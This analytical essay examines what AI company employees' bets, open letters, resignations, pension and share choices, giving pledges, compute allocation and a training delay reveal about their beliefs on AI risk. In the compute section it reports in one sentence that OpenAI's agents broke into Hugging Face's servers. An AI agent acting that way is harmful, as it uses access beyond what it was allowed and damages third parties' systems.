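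The winner of a bet on rapid growth can live to collect, but the money may be worth less to them by then. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the break-even probability is 20%. But people in such a boom would probably be much richer, so an extra dollar would matter less to them. If it were worth half as much to MacAskill's side as a dollar in an ordinary year, they would have to put the probability above one third to expect to gain from the bet.

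### What insiders have bet on

In late February 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had told staff about the firing in an internal message earlier in the year. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades.

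Polymarket records its trades on a public ledger under pseudonyms, so outsiders can look for suspicious patterns. Unusual Whales, a company that sells financial data, examined bets on OpenAI since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (trading accounts) as suspected insider trades, using signs such as account age, trading history and bet size. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets that had never traded before staked $309,486 on the right outcome. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, a new wallet bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never traded again.

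These patterns are suspicious but don't prove that 60 employees were trading, because one person can open many wallets and someone outside the company may have heard a leak. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* instead measures whether unlikely bets win too often. Among Polymarket bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less, 14% win overall, but 25% win in political markets. A high success rate across many bets is harder to explain by luck than one well-timed purchase.

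The flagged bets were about the release dates of products such as Sora and GPT-5, and whether Altman would keep his job, not about danger. In December 2025 The Information described four more accounts that together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. GPT-5.2 came out two days before that deadline. The case with the largest sums was also unrelated to risk. In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer who, they allege, bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Fortune (2026) reported that those bets were on which people Google would list as its top trending searches of the year.

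Insiders prefer questions about product launches because an employee who has seen the launch calendar can be almost certain of the answer and collect within days. Seeing a worrying safety test only somewhat raises the probability an employee assigns to an event that may never happen. Researchers can therefore use insider trading on AI to learn what staff know about their employer's plans, but they can learn almost nothing from it about what staff fear.

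### Bans on trading

Employers have good reasons to ban this trading, but their bans also exclude the traders whose beliefs a researcher would most like to see. OpenAI forbids staff to use confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Semafor contacted more than 100 firms for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), published in March, and found that few had explicit rules, but others have since introduced them. Apple restricted its employees' participation in November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

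Polymarket and Kalshi disagree about insider trading, or at least they used to. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* recounts that Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praised the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", while Kalshi says it bans insider trading.

A rule against using confidential information technically allows staff to bet on their opinions. In practice, an engineer can't separate her opinion of a model's safety from the test results she has read, and a cautious person won't bet at all. The insiders who still bet are those willing to break the rules, usually through new accounts that hide their identity. If a contract on a serious AI accident trades at 2 cents, the low price doesn't show that staff are unworried about accidents, because worried staff may be obeying the policy and not betting.

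### Markets inside companies

A company can avoid this problem by running a market for its own staff, who are then allowed to trade on what they know. Google opened one in 2005, where employees bet play money, exchangeable for raffle tickets, on questions such as launch dates and the number of Gmail users. Bo Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz studied the trades and found that prices were too optimistic about Google, that new employees were especially optimistic, and that the bias grew after the company's shares rose. People who sat near one another also tended to make similar trades. In a later study of markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third company, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that prices were nevertheless more accurate than the companies' expert forecasters, with squared errors up to 25% smaller.

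A frontier developer could use such a market to ask whether its next model will pass a safety test on schedule, or whether it will have to report a critical safety incident to California within six months. These questions settle soon, and the prices would show how confident staff are in the company's precautions. The Google results suggest that the prices would be too reassuring, particularly at a fast-growing company with many new hires. Staff would also need an outside operator to hide their trades from managers, since betting on an accident looks disloyal. Some traders could also influence the result, for example by delaying a test or deciding that an incident wasn't serious enough to report.

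### Interest rates and share prices

Bond and share prices reflect the beliefs of all investors, and AI developers are a tiny minority of them. Even if every employee of a frontier developer expected extinction by 2035, the interest rate on US government debt would hardly change. Economists have nevertheless used these prices to test whether people with money at stake take transformative AI seriously.

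Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that such investors should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders must then offer more interest to attract savings. In its textbook form, the argument is

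real interest rate ≈ ρ + δ + γg,

where ρ is impatience, δ the yearly chance of extinction, g the expected growth of consumption, and γ a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. A 20% chance of extinction over ten years is about 2.2% a year, so if everyone believed in it, rates would rise by roughly two percentage points. That is nearly the same gap as in the pay-now bet, because the reasoning is the same. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for beneficial transformative AI, would raise rates far more.

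In their original essay on the idea, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth would raise company profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and the prospect of extinction would also lower prices.

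In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how US government bond yields, the interest rates investors earn by holding the bonds, changed around the release of new AI models. Their updated version of July 2026 covers 30 release dates at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

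The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but chance can't be ruled out. After correction for the number of bonds tested, the result is statistically significant for the 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039), but not for 30 (p = 0.132). If the pattern is real, the simplest model implies that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. It seems odd that good news about AI progress would have either effect. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) also finds that the pattern depends on the type of model, and that yields rise around releases of models that anyone can download and run.

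In other models, yields can fall as hopes for AI rise. If the gains go mainly to shareholders, the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer even as the economy booms. In a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca of New York University, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). If Maresca is right, low interest rates don't show that investors dismiss transformative AI, let alone that the people building it do.

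## Signed statements and resignations

Signed statements usually give the signers' names and employers, whereas a bond yield can't be traced to a particular developer. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. What we can learn about their beliefs from such a statement depends on what the text commits signers to, what they risk or give up by signing, who was asked to sign, and what share of those asked did.

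### What the signers agreed to

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need in order to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now or say what would justify a slowdown later. Its main claim about danger is that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than people can understand or control it. It gives no probability and never mentions extinction.

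Some of the coverage overstated what the letter asked for. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, correctly wrote that the letter "is not a call to stop". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026) for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that "they don't want a pause".

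The letter's vagueness was probably deliberate. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase "emerging risks" lets the public think of models that break out of test environments while signers think of machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agrees that the phrase is ambiguous on purpose but defends it, arguing that a blunter letter would have had fewer and less prominent signers. That is a good reason to word a petition vaguely, but it makes the petition a poor survey of what signers believe, because a signature shows only that someone accepts the mildest reasonable reading of the text.

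The signers' comments show that people with very different views of the risk signed the letter. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks the most likely outcomes are good. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic calls what the industry is doing "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Each counts as one signature. Mowshowitz concludes from the letter that many staff are "terrified" of what might happen next. Some of them are, but the other thousand signers didn't agree to that by signing.

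### What share of staff signed

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026) contains a copy of the list from late on the first day, with 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 five days later, and in September Fortune still reported more than 1,300. Nobody seems to have published a later breakdown by company, so the last column below assumes that each company's count grew at the same rate as the total.

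| Company | Signers on 28 July | Estimated staff | Share on 28 July | Share at 1,324 signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% | about 11% |
| OpenAI (LinkedIn figure) | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% | about 4% |
| OpenAI (The Information's figure) | 330 | 4,500 | 7.3% | about 9% |
| Google (DeepMind staff only) | 191 | 10,219 | 1.9% | about 2% |

Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz, took staff numbers from LinkedIn, where anyone, including contractors and former staff, can list a company as their employer. Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart from The Information, lists roughly 4,500 OpenAI employees in July. That figure may be out of date, because Fortune reported the same number in March, along with a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI hired steadily, it had about 6,000 staff in July, and about 5% of them signed on the first day. Google's share is,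 if anything, too high, because its signers include people outside DeepMind, such as a security chief at Google Cloud. Meta had 62 signers among tens of thousands of employees, most of whom don't work on frontier models.

Anthropic's staff were the most likely to sign, at around one in ten. The rest did not necessarily disagree, because a petition records only the people who sign it. The share who sign is the share who agree multiplied by the share of those people who sign. If half of the Anthropic staff who agreed with the statement signed it, then 19% agreed, but if only a tenth of them did, then 96% agreed. Similarly, a threefold difference in signing rates between companies could come entirely from how many people heard about the letter in time.

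Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, thought the text too weak, had a policy of never signing anything, worried about their career, or not known the letter existed. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, according to Notebookcheck. They had clearly gathered signatures before publication, but they haven't said whom they approached. Mowshowitz thinks they concentrated on prominent people. Even for prominent people, a missing name is weak evidence of disagreement. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were not among the names published on the first day. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, and one of the signers from Google cites Hassabis as a public supporter of being able to slow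 down.

About a third of Google's signers withheld their names, compared with about a quarter of Anthropic's and a sixth of those at OpenAI and Meta. If fear of the employer were the main reason, Anthropic should have had the smallest share of anonymous signers, since its chief executive had signed. Some people were probably more worried about strangers on the internet or visa trouble than about their managers.

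### Reasons in the signers' own words

Seventy of the first 1,134 signers left a public comment. By a fairly strict count, 21 of those 70 mention competition, usually to say that no company or country can slow down alone. Only about seven clearly refer to extinction, human survival or humanity no longer being in charge. Eight have reservations about how pacing would work, for example that it might concentrate power or let China get ahead. Another reader might sort a few comments differently, but would still find far more about competition than about extinction.

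The low number for extinction doesn't mean that the other 63 people dismiss it. They were explaining why they supported a letter that doesn't mention it, and they knew that politicians and employers would read their comments. The comments are better evidence about motive. Many describe a trap in which everyone would prefer to go slower but competition prevents it, which matches the reason some researchers gave Jasmine Sun for staying in their jobs. This explanation is also flattering, because it blames the race. Only one commenter, Swante Scholz of Google, explicitly worries that "my company is contributing" to the problem.

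John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Jeff Klingner of Google gave a different reason for signing. They wanted to create *common knowledge*, where everyone knows an opinion is widespread and knows that everyone else knows it too. This is the opposite of preference falsification. The names matter more than the wording for this purpose, so someone may sign a text they find too weak, or too strong in places, just to be counted.

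Writing a comment takes more effort than signing, and the share of signers who wrote one differs a lot between companies. It was 23% at Meta (14 of 62), 8% at Google, 5% at OpenAI and 4% at Anthropic. Perhaps signers feel more strongly at companies where fewer people sign. But only 14 people at Meta wrote comments, so a single enthusiastic team could account for the difference.

### When the chief executive signs too

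Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies officially endorsed it after it was published. The endorsements were a success for the organisers, but they made each signature weaker evidence of what staff believe.

A signature is evidence of agreement only insofar as people who agree are more likely to sign than people who don't. Suppose that if no executives sign a statement, 10% of the people who agree with it sign and 0.5% of those who don't, a ratio of 20 to 1. An observer who initially thought a given engineer was as likely to agree as not would be 95% confident that she agreed after seeing her signature. If the chief executive signs, signing becomes safer for people who agree, and 20% of them do it. But some people with no opinion now sign to be seen supporting the boss, which raises the share to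 5% among those who don't agree. The list is much longer, but the ratio has fallen to 4 to 1, so the observer can be only 80% confident about any one name.

Those percentages are invented, and there is some evidence that the pressure to sign was weak. After both endorsements and a day of headlines, the list grew by only about 190 names in five days. In November 2023, by contrast, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board bring Altman back. The value of their shares depended on the outcome, and not signing would have been conspicuous. If nearly everyone had felt that kind of pressure to sign this list, it would probably have drawn far more than 3% to 10% of staff.

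The endorsements commit the companies to little. OpenAI said in its endorsement that AI may have to be paced "at some point in the future". Anthropic supports the statement, but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the company's October filing for investors to mean that it won't pace itself unless the rest of the industry does too. That position is consistent with the statement, which is about the lack of any way to slow down together. A company that privately thought the danger was exaggerated could have endorsed the statement just as easily, perhaps hoping that any future rules would also bind its competitors.

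### Two earlier letters

The best-known earlier declaration is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023. It states that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers, like some signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, wanted to create common knowledge, and Time reported their view that people found it hard to voice such concerns. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

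Two months earlier, well-known academics had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who signed it. The company leaders were willing to say that AI might cause extinction as long as the text didn't ask them to do anything about it. We can't tell from the letters whether they were insincere about the risk or believed in it and thought a pause was a bad remedy.

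The 2023 statement is more useful than *Pacing the Frontier* for research on beliefs about extinction because it names that outcome, though it requests no particular action. *Pacing the Frontier* requests an action without mentioning extinction. Even so, a person could sign the 2023 statement and call the risk "a global priority" whether they thought its probability was 1% or 50%. The statement also can't be used to estimate the share of staff who agree with it, because the organisers published only the names of sufficiently prominent signatories.

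In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the US Department of War use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Signing it took more courage than signing *Pacing the Frontier*, because signers were opposing the government in an ongoing dispute and asking their own employer to give up business. Staff could sign anonymously after the organisers verified their employment. Outsiders who trusted the organisers could therefore count anonymous signers, but those signers had to reveal their identities to the organisers first. The letter is good evidence that its signers objected to these two uses of AI, but it doesn't show whether they thought AI posed any risk of extinction.

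### Resignations as costly signals

Signing any of these letters takes little sacrifice, so a signature is weak evidence of belief. A *costly signal* is an act that requires a sacrifice people wouldn't make unless they held the belief it expresses. The usual example is giving up a well-paid job, but people often do that for ordinary reasons, so a resignation is convincing only if it involves a further sacrifice that someone leaving for an ordinary reason would have avoided.

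Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic. He announced his departure on 7 September 2026, writing that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had been there for four months, and staff have to stay for six before any of their shares vest, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Someone who was only tired of the job could have waited until November and left with shares. Axios notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and had presumably vested. Their resignations are weaker evidence of sincere concern, though they may have been just as sincere.

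Coxon told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That answers the charge of marketing fairly well in his case. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he said neither company was acting responsibly, and a public backlash against AI would probably hurt both. His OpenAI shares may also have made the loss easier to bear, and a sacrifice is weaker evidence of belief when the person can comfortably afford it. The value of what he gave up isn't public.

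Coxon had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier. His entry on the list gives his name and employer, just like the entries of colleagues who think the most likely outcomes are good, so readers could not have told from it that he was close to resigning.

People leave for many reasons, and three in particular could explain a resignation like this without any strong belief about extinction.

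An employee with a grievance against a manager may cite AI risk as a more dignified reason to leave. But people with grievances usually accuse someone of something, and Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He objected that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. This makes a grudge less likely, though a private quarrel could still have affected the timing. His resignation also isn't evidence of misconduct at Anthropic.

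*New plans.* A person who leaves for a better offer has a motive to present the move as a matter of conscience. Giving up the unvested shares makes this explanation less likely, unless the new job couldn't wait two months or made up for the loss. Later joining a competitor would undermine the stated reason, while campaigning unpaid for a long time would support it.

*Attention.* By the time Coxon spoke to Axios, more than 115 million people had viewed his post, and fame on that scale can lead to book contracts and speaking fees. He couldn't have counted on this, because most resignation posts get little attention. He could also have had both the shares and most of the attention by waiting. But giving up the shares made a better story, and Axios ran a separate article about it. An ambitious person might have foreseen that, but relying on it would have been a strange gamble.

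Coxon's own explanation fits his case better than any of these, so it is reasonable to accept that he believes what he wrote. It is less clear how likely he thinks extinction is, because "could kill us all" does not specify a probability.

### What one departure says about the others

Coxon also made claims about his colleagues. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff have not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but feel locked in a race. His sacrifice makes it more credible that he believes this, but it doesn't make him a better judge of several thousand people, most of whom he can't have met in four months.

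Coxon's resignation is almost no evidence of how common his opinion is. If 1% of Anthropic's roughly 5,500 staff were as alarmed as he is, about 55 people might resign in the same way, and if half were, about 2,750 might. Either group could easily produce one public resignation in a year. Quiet departures are no better evidence, since some people who leave are bound by agreements not to criticise their former employer and many just want to get on with a new job.

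Corroboration from people who stayed is more useful. In a post saying that Coxon was right about what staff believe, Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both men presumably still had a financial interest in the company, which was expected to list on the stock market within weeks. Posting the warnings would have cost them money if investors took them as a reason to stay away, but may have cost them nothing if investors took them as a sign of how powerful the product was.

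Hubinger and Marks backed Coxon's account of what staff believe, but neither is reported to have agreed that Anthropic acts irresponsibly, and both kept their jobs. Both lead safety teams, whose members are probably more worried than most staff. Marks's claim about seniority fits the many senior names on the July list, but the organisers seem to have sought them out. An anonymous survey that asked for rank in two or three broad bands could test the claim directly.

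## Inferring beliefs from money, careers and company decisions

Economists often work out what people believe and want from what they choose, a method called *revealed preference*. It doesn't rely on people answering questions truthfully. But a choice reflects both beliefs and desires, and a single act fits many combinations of the two, which economists call an *identification problem*. For example, few of the staff who say that AI could kill everyone have resigned as Jacob Coxon did, but that doesn't by itself show that the rest don't mean what they say.

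### Why a worried engineer might take the job

Take an engineer who gives catastrophe a 20% chance and has an offer from a frontier developer. Let W be how much more the job is worth to her than her next-best one, in dollars, counting pay, status and interest. Let L be the dollar value she puts on avoiding a catastrophe, p₀ the probability of one if she declines the job, and p₁ the probability if she accepts. She should accept if

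W > (p₁ − p₀) × L.

Her 20% estimate affects her choice only through the difference between p₁ and p₀, which is how much she expects her choice to change the risk. That difference is tiny for almost any one person. Another engineer who puts the risk at 0.2% will make the same choice if she has the same preferences and expects to change the risk by the same amount.

If she thinks her presence lowers the risk, the right-hand side is negative, and she might even accept a worse job. Say she expects to reduce the risk by one in a million, from 20% to 19.9999%, and values avoiding catastrophe at $1 trillion, or about $125 for each person alive. She would then give up to $1 million to work there.

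If she expects to *raise* the risk by one in a million, the job has to be worth at least $1 million more to her than the alternative. The $100 million offers that a few researchers have received are far above that threshold. Someone who cares only about her own family might set L at $50 million, and then an extra $50 is enough.

She may also think that an equally good engineer would take the post in her place. Then p₁ and p₀ are equal, and any preference for the job will do. For a whole company, the argument is that a worse company would take its place. Let a be the risk if this company builds very powerful AI, b the risk if a more careless rival does, and s the chance that the rival succeeds if this company stops. Assuming no catastrophe if nobody builds it, stopping leaves a risk of s × b. Continuing is therefore safer if

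a < s × b, or s > a / b.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), imagines an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if a competitor does. The chance of a bad outcome is then 20% with Anthropic (a) and 40% with the competitor (b), so Anthropic should continue if it thinks a rival has a better than 50% chance of succeeding without it.

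Later conduct can help to separate these reasons.

| Her reason for joining | What she would probably do later | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Her work lowers the risk | Turn down a better-paid post with no bearing on safety | Staying on after managers cancel the work |
| A worse company would take the lead | Support rules that bind every company, including her own | Opposing such rules, or moving to the worse company |
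| The pay | Leave for a higher offer, or once her shares vest | Giving most of the money away |

An engineer who sees almost no risk would behave much like one who sees a lot of risk but works there for the pay, so their behavior at work is a poor way to tell them apart.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company run as Anthropic tries to be lowers the overall risk from AI by existing, and he rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed, as in a throw of dice. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", which raises the risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), says he knows many researchers who think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. These researchers and Amodei might agree exactly on how dangerous AI is and disagree only about whether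 Anthropic raises or lowers the danger. That disagreement is enough for one person to work there and another to protest outside.

### Pensions and shares

A pension is useful only if the saver is alive to collect it and money still matters. Someone who expects catastrophe therefore has a reason to save less, while an unworried person would save as usual. The effect is weaker than it sounds. Imagine that an engineer who saw no risk would value a dollar in her pension exactly as much as a dollar today, and that her employer adds m dollars for each one she pays in. If she gives catastrophe before retirement a probability p, she should keep contributing as long as

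(1 − p) × (1 + m) > 1, or p < m / (1 + m).

If an employer adds 50 cents for each dollar a saver contributes, she should contribute unless she puts the risk of catastrophe above 33%. If the employer matches her contributions in full, the threshold is 50%. Tax relief raises it further, and some accounts let savers take money out early. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost as likely as not can therefore still sensibly pay into a pension.

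Low saving is just as ambiguous. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may see no need for a pension, but so may someone who expects it to make everybody rich. Someone who fears AI will leave them in a "permanent underclass" has reason to save more. Many people also never change the pension contribution their employer set for them.

The documented evidence on pension saving is anecdotal. In summer 2022 an AI alignment researcher reportedly said at a London party that nobody at their workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Other people who work on catastrophic risk say they contribute as usual. Nothing indicates that any of these people worked for a frontier developer. Developers' payroll records would be better evidence because they would show how many staff on each team miss out on part of their employer's matching contributions.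 Giving up that money is unusual enough to need an explanation, but the reason could be an ordinary one, such as a mortgage.

Share sales are even harder to interpret. Someone who fears extinction has a reason to sell shares and spend the money, but no reason to move it into bonds or cash, which would become equally worthless. Someone who fears a smaller disaster, after which governments would restrict AI companies, has a reason to sell and keep the cash. But an employee who isn't worried may also sell, because financial advisers tell people not to keep their savings in the company that pays their salary. An employee who keeps their shares may be confident that the technology is safe, or may just expect AI to be enormously profitable if it doesn't cause a disaster.

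Holding Anthropic shares doesn't yet show what an employee believes. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. The seven co-founders face restrictions of up to a year. Once staff can sell, how they use the proceeds will be better evidence of their beliefs than whether they sell.

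### Giving the money away

Amodei and the other co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a promise worth $112 billion at the price set for the stock market listing. The pledge is better evidence of their motives than of how risky they think AI is. In a January essay, Amodei justified it by citing a "level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A founder who thought AI was perfectly safe but likely to make a few people extremely rich could have made the same pledge.

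If the founders keep the pledge, that will be evidence against the idea that they build AI mainly for personal wealth, but weaker evidence than the 80% figure suggests. The remaining 20% would still leave them about $4 billion each, on average. They would also keep most of their influence. Through a jointly owned company, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and according to Sataua, each keeps a say in how that company votes even after giving away all but 2% of the shares they held at the listing. A founder who wanted power over the future of AI and had little interest in luxury could give away that much and lose almost nothing they cared about. Anthropic's own filing also describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

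About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a separate programme for donating shares. Canelakes reports that the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. A long-serving employee can direct $4 to charity by giving up $1. This makes the pledge a less impressive sacrifice, but it doesn't explain why employees give at all, since a selfish person would have no reason to give up the dollar.

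The timing and destination of the gifts could be evidence of how likely employees think a catastrophe is. An employee who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe within ten years has reason to give soon, and to fund work that might prevent it. An employee without that worry can fund malaria nets, or leave the money for years in a donor-advised fund, which has no deadline for passing money on to charities. But a worried employee may also choose malaria nets, because they think safety research already has more money than good ideas.

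### Moves into safety work

Employees who worry about risk would be more willing than others to move from teams that make models more capable to teams trying to make them safe, even for less pay or prestige. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, went further and resigned in May 2024. He complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. He then joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research. That move is consistent with believing that a careful developer lowers the risk, but not with believing that nobody should build such systems.

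Anthropic has recently reassigned many staff itself. Amodei said in November that dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, had switched indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders. When managers reassign someone, the move is evidence of what the managers believe. To learn what staff believe, a researcher would need to know who asked to move, who refused, and who gradually returns to their old work when the pressure eases.

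### Computing power promised and delivered

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team that Leike led with Ilya Sutskever 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Keeping the promise would have been a sacrifice, because computing power was the resource every team wanted most. But the promise was poor evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because outsiders couldn't check whether the company was keeping it and there was no penalty for breaking it. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

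Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have mattered less over time, because it covered a share of the 2023 computing supply, not of later purchases. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. At that rate, 20% of the 2023 level would be less than 1% of the 2026 level.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring was adding about 20% to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This computing power is for monitoring its models, whereas the 20% it promised in 2023 was for research into controlling much more capable ones. The announcement came a month after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, and a company that only wanted to avoid lawsuits would have had good reason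 to pay for the monitoring.

In September, Anthropic published its own estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect such numbers to change if companies agreed to slow down together.

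Anthropic's chief executive talks about a 25% chance of things going very badly, but that belief doesn't imply that any particular percentage should go to safety, even if six per cent sounds low. Some safety research needs clever people more than chips, so a worried company might spend heavily on salaries and little on computing. An unworried company might still spend a lot on alignment because customers dislike models that ignore instructions. The estimate also covers a single week and depends on what Anthropic counted as safety. A series of such estimates, with a fixed definition and an outside check, would at least show whether the share falls before a product launch.

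### A dropped promise and a six-week delay

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that unilateral commitment. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure.

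The removal could reflect a fall in concern, but the condition s > a / b shows why it need not. In 2023 Anthropic's leaders may have hoped that others would make similar promises, so that a pause would slow the whole field. If they had given up that hope by 2026, they would have seen less point in stopping alone, even if they thought AI was just as dangerous as before. Less charitably, they may never have expected to keep the promise once doing so would hurt the company. The removal shows that the promise was weaker evidence of concern than it appeared, because Anthropic could withdraw it.

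Nine months later, on 30 November, when no such promise was in force, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could last longer if needed.

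He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The visible costs are more modest. Anthropic's existing products stay on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened that morning, a paper gain of at least $70 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The delay may not have caused the rise, because unconfirmed rumours of a code-breaking discovery at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend.

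The computing cost is easier to bound. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Leaving all of it idle for six weeks would have wasted about $4.6 billion. But Anthropic can use the chips for customers or experiments, so the real loss is probably a small fraction of that. RogerDearnaley adds that safety problems delayed OpenAI by a similar amount of time this autumn. If so, Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest rival. Moving more than 100 people out of the teams that build models could well cost more than the delay.

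The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the effect of the 42-day delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The postponement is much shorter than the delay mostly because Anthropic's staff continue their other research while they wait, and the later run can use the better methods they find.

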